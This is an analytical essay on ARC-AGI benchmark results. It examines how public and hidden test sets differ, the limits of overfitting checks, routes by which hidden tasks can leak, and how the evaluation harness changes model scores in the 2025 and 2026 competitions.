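The gap may soon be impossible to see for the best models. ARC Prize measured GPT-6 Astra at 99.9% on the semi-private games with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. Its public score could be at most 0.1 percentage points higher, no matter how closely the model was fitted to the public games.

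### What can the agreement rule detect?

ARC Prize's limits on the gap can catch a system that has only memorised the public answers, since it would score very high on the public set and very low on the semi-private set. The limits are much less reliable for detecting subtler overfitting.

On ARC-AGI-1, the ten-point limit cannot flag very weak systems, and it may be too strict for systems with mid-range scores. If the hidden tasks were harder by 0.6 in log-odds, the expected drop would exceed ten points for every system with a public score between about 27% and 83%, even without overfitting.

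If the two ARC-AGI-2 sets were simple random draws, a system that had not overfitted would often exceed the three-point limit by chance. A system that solves half the tasks would exceed it about 64% of the time, and any system scoring between about 14% and 86% would exceed it more often than not. Calibration lowers that risk, because sets matched for difficulty differ less than random draws do. How much it helps is unknown, because that depends on how closely difficulty for people matches difficulty for AI systems.

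Even with perfectly matched sets, some false alarms would remain because ARC Prize uses a single run. If other systems vary from run to run as much as the small model that Nguyen and Trinh tested repeatedly, about a quarter of sound submissions would fall outside the three-point limit from this variation alone.

The rule can also miss tuning because it doesn't account for which score is higher. Suppose an untuned ARC-AGI-3 system would score 10 points higher on the semi-private games than on the public ones. Its developer could raise the public score by 25 points through tuning before the difference reached the 15-point limit, and the two scores would be equal after the first 10 points. The rule also can't reliably detect fitting to ARC tasks in general, which Chollet and colleagues believe is already happening on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

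## How should the gap change the way we read ARC-AGI progress?

ARC-AGI scores have risen far more than the gap can explain. The gap can still distort how large the rise looks, especially on ARC-AGI-1, so it is safest to compare scores from the same hidden set and the same harness. A small gap is also less reassuring than it seems, because information about hidden tasks can leak and a model can be well prepared for ARC puzzles in general.

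### Trends that mix sets

Vahdati and colleagues chart the best ARC-AGI-1 score over time, leaving out systems tested on fewer than 100 tasks. The best score rises 54 points, from 39% for icecuber in 2020 to 93% for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. But icecuber's score is from the public set, while Opus 4.6's is from the semi-private set. Icecuber scored 17% on semi-private tasks, so the rise on that set is 76 points, or nearly 13 points a year instead of 9.

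The size of the error depends on which set each score comes from:

- If the first score is public and the last is hidden, the apparent rise equals the hidden rise minus the gap at the start.
- If both scores are public, the apparent rise equals the hidden rise plus the gap at the end minus the gap at the start.

If a trend line uses only public scores, a constant gap makes the whole line too high but doesn't change its slope. The slope is wrong only if the gap changes, which can happen without any change in overfitting. For example, if the hidden tasks are harder by 0.6 in log-odds, a system that improves from 50% to 95% on public tasks improves from 35% to 91% on hidden ones. That is a rise of 45 points on the public tasks and 56 on the hidden ones.

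The choice of starting point can matter even more than the gap. Another chart by Vahdati and colleagues starts the ARC-AGI-1 line at 78.8% in 2020, which leaves a rise of only 14 points to Opus 4.6. The 78.8% appears to come from a system by Kolev, tested on 100 tasks. Elsewhere in the same survey, they write that no documented approach reached 20% before 2024, which fits icecuber's hidden scores but not its public one.

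Averages have a similar problem, because the strongest models mostly have only semi-private scores. On ARC-AGI-2, the survey's median is 8.2% for public scores and 26.0% for semi-private ones. A trend line that switched from the public median to the semi-private one would rise by nearly 18 points even if no system had improved.

The same caution applies to a comparison that Vahdati and colleagues use to criticise weak testing. Systems tested on fewer than 100 tasks average 65.6%, against 38.8% for the rest, and the researchers call the difference inflation. Some of it probably is, since a developer can pick easy tasks for a small test. But the two averages come from different systems, so we can't use them to work out how much any one score was inflated.

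Mixing public and semi-private scores matters less when the change is very large. The survey lists HRM at 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 and 5% on ARC-AGI-2, a relative drop of 87%. ARC Prize's semi-private scores for HRM are 32% and 2%, a relative drop of 94%, so HRM does badly on ARC-AGI-2 in both sets of scores.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The yearly competition gives a cleaner trend because the final ranking always uses private tasks. The best private score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24.03% in 2025, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a best score of 91.25% in December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, achieved the 2026 score with a system that runs offline, and three other teams also passed 85%.

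That is a rise of 67 points in one year, or about 81 more tasks on a 120-task set. The mean gap between public and semi-private scores on ARC-AGI-2 is only 2 points, so mixing scores from the two sets could not plausibly explain the rise.

Entrants also see semi-private scores while the contest is running, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* keeps this arrangement for 2026. These scores are easy to confuse with public scores. Kaggle calls the running table the "public leaderboard" because anyone can see it, but the tasks used for scoring are hidden.

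This label has already caused errors. NVIDIA, whose researchers made up the NVARC team, announced that NVARC had come first on the public leaderboard with 27.64%. A later version of the announcement keeps the words "public leaderboard" but changes the score to 24.03%, which is the private result. Neither score comes from the public evaluation set.

In 2025, the two contest scores were fairly close:

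| Team | During the contest | Final (private) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 27.64% | 24.03% | 3.6 points |
| MindsAI | 15.42% | 12.64% | 2.8 points |

MindsAI's score of 15.42% comes from the results post by ARC Prize (2025), which does not specify the evaluation set. It is probably the semi-private score, because the post lists 12.64% as the private score.

Neither drop is good evidence of overfitting. At NVARC's level, the difference between scores on two random sets of 120 tasks has a standard error of 5.6 points. Competitors can also submit repeatedly and keep their best result, which is partly luck. If scores vary between runs as much as Nguyen and Trinh found for a small model, the best of ten runs of the same system will average about 3 points above its true level. A single private run doesn't have this advantage, so the score should fall even if the sets are equally hard.

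Faisal gives only Chen's private score for 2026, so we can't calculate the winner's drop from public to private. We can still compare semi-private scores from the two years. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the 2026 leaderboard, 8 points above NVARC's 27.64% the year before.

Researchers sometimes compare scores from different sets. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, a solver without neural networks, and describes its 13.33% on the public set as "on par with" the top three private scores from 2025. That score is close to third place (12.64%) but well below first. Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC's solution and scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. This is 7.5 points above NVARC's private score, but only 3.9 points above its leaderboard score,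 which is the fairer comparison.

News reports can mix scores from different task sets and different models. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq scored 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks using GPT-5.2. Poetiq's verified semi-private score of 54% came from a version built on Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model probably explains most of the 21-point difference, since typical gaps on ARC-AGI-2 are small, but we can't confirm that from these two scores alone.

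### Does a narrowing gap mean the hidden tasks have leaked?

ARC Prize treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private set has been exposed. But the gap also narrows as scores approach 100%, because the public score can't go any higher than that. If semi-private tasks are harder by 0.6 in log-odds, a system that scores 99% on public tasks will score less than 1 point lower on semi-private ones, even if nothing has leaked.

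Comparing failure rates helps to show whether the gap is shrinking because scores are approaching the ceiling or because hidden tasks have leaked. Near the top of the scale, a difference of 0.6 in log-odds means that a system fails hidden tasks about 1.8 times as often as public ones. That ratio should stay roughly constant in the first case and fall in the second. o3-preview's ratio barely changed between its smaller and larger runs, though its gap nearly halved. The comparison is unreliable for the very best systems, because a score of 99% on 120 tasks leaves the equivalent of only 1.2 failures.

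A steady gap doesn't rule out leakage of the semi-private tasks. Suppose a system would score 40% on public tasks and 36% on semi-private ones without prior exposure to either. If contamination adds 20 points to the public score and leakage adds 20 to the semi-private one, the scores become 60% and 56%. The gap is still 4 points, but both scores are 20 points too high.

None of these checks is possible for most recent commercial models, because they have no public score.

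### How can information about hidden tasks get out?

One way tasks could leak is through the companies whose models ARC Prize tests. Their servers receive each task's demonstrations and test input, though ARC Prize can keep the answers. Keeping them offers limited protection, because the demonstrations are complete examples of the rule, and a person or a strong model could work out the missing answer. Chollet and colleagues therefore say the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks carry some risk of leakage, and call the private ones "theoretically free" of it.

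In June 2026, ARC Prize decided not to run Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on its hidden tasks because of the model's data-retention terms. This protected the tasks but left the leaderboard without a result for a leading model. A flat stretch on the leaderboard can therefore reflect a dispute about terms rather than a lack of progress in what models can do.

Faisal reports that a later version of the model, Claude Fable 5.2, does have a result, leading the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard at 81.2% with the standard harness. ARC Prize's November policy requires every tested company to agree to keep no copy of the tasks, so Anthropic presumably accepted such terms for that version.

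Reported scores are the other way information about the private tasks can leak. A single whole-number score out of 100 has 101 possible values, so it carries less than seven bits of information. The risk on ARC-AGI-1 came from reporting about 10,000 scores on the same private tasks.

For the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues kept private scores secret until the contest closed and required teams to publish their solutions before receiving their private scores. They also changed how Kaggle reported scores, to limit what teams could learn from repeated submissions.

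These changes protect the private set but shift the risk to the semi-private one. The 2025 contest had 15,154 entries, so it may have produced more scores on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in one season than the earlier contests did on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks in four seasons. In 2026, Faisal counts 98,208 entries across the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 competitions. The semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks have also gone to companies' servers, so they are exposed through both contest scores and those servers.

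This makes the private scores better evidence of progress. Chen's 91.25% comes from tasks that ARC Prize does not send to AI companies, and entrants could not tune against their private scores during the contest.

### Can a model overfit tasks it has never seen?

ARC Prize first argued in December 2025, and Chollet and colleagues repeated in their technical report the next month, that a model could do well on both public and hidden tasks and still be poor at learning something truly new. A model that has only memorised public tasks will do badly on hidden ones. But reasoning models can also solve tasks somewhat different from those they have seen, if they know the broader domain. A model trained on a great deal of ARC material could therefore do well on both sets if the hidden tasks closely resemble the public ones.

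Chollet and colleagues believe this is happening on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though they can't tell whether it is deliberate. Their evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour names for digits even though the prompt didn't mention those names.

The colour names are good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material. But the argument also requires that this training raised the model's score on hidden tasks and that the ability it gained doesn't extend much beyond ARC, and the colour names don't show either. A model could know that 3 means green and still have to work out every puzzle from its demonstrations. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure the size of the effect.

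Other results make it plausible that familiarity with ARC-style puzzles helps. NVARC trained on generated puzzles, which Vahdati and colleagues number at 103,000 in one passage and 266,000 in another. Chollet and colleagues credit this synthetic data with improving NVARC's performance. Still, preparing a small model for a contest is different from training a general model on the web, so NVARC's result can't show how much Gemini gained from such familiarity.

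A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with ARC-like data and one without, and compare their scores on the hidden tasks. An easier test would be to present the same hidden tasks in an unfamiliar notation. A sharp drop in a model's score would suggest that the model relies on knowing the format.

People also disagree about what counts as overfitting. In most of machine learning, a system generalises if it does well on unseen examples from the same source. By that standard, a high private score is a success, however many similar puzzles the system trained on. Chollet wants ARC-AGI to measure how efficiently a system learns things that neither it nor its developer could prepare for, and heavy preparation undermines that measurement. Chen's 91.25% is therefore strong evidence that offline systems can now solve ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but weaker evidence about their ability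 to learn in general.

The gap can't reveal preparation for ARC puzzles in general, because that preparation raises public and hidden scores together. Calibrating the two sets to match doesn't help either. It makes a gap easier to interpret, but it may also make the hidden tasks more similar to the public ones, which worries Chollet and colleagues.

A change of format is more informative, and ARC-AGI-3 at first seemed to support their view. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2, but the later GPT-5.5 scored only 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3's interactive games. Much of the drop may have come from how ARC Prize ran the test. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and removed its oldest moves once the history grew too long. A model tested this way has to keep working out the game again, even if it is good at learning.

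### The harness can matter more than the set

The clearest example is GPT-6 Astra, which ARC Prize ran on the same semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider adapter also uses the provider's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference |
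|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |

ARC Prize's headline figures are the best scores with each harness, 62.7% and 99.9%, but these come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the two harnesses' scores differ by 36 to 60 points. That is much larger than the 5.5-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's public and semi-private scores. At most settings, it is also larger than the widest public-to-semi-private drop in the 2026 survey, 37.8 points.

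At maximum effort, the run with the adapter cost about $17,000, against $26,000 with the standard harness, so the higher score did not depend on a bigger budget.

Other models show similar differences. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with an adapter, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 49.8% and 97.5%. The harness can change which model seems best. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness, but no model can beat GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% with the adapter.

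It can also exaggerate a trend. GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8% in July 2026. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, a rise of 55 points. With the adapter score, the rise would be 92 points, but 37 of those come from changing the harness and effort setting.

The standard harness is the same for every company, but the adapter is closer to how people use the models, so neither is clearly the right choice. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepts settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He concedes that this creates "a potential parity issue" between companies, and asks that the settings and cost be clearly reported.
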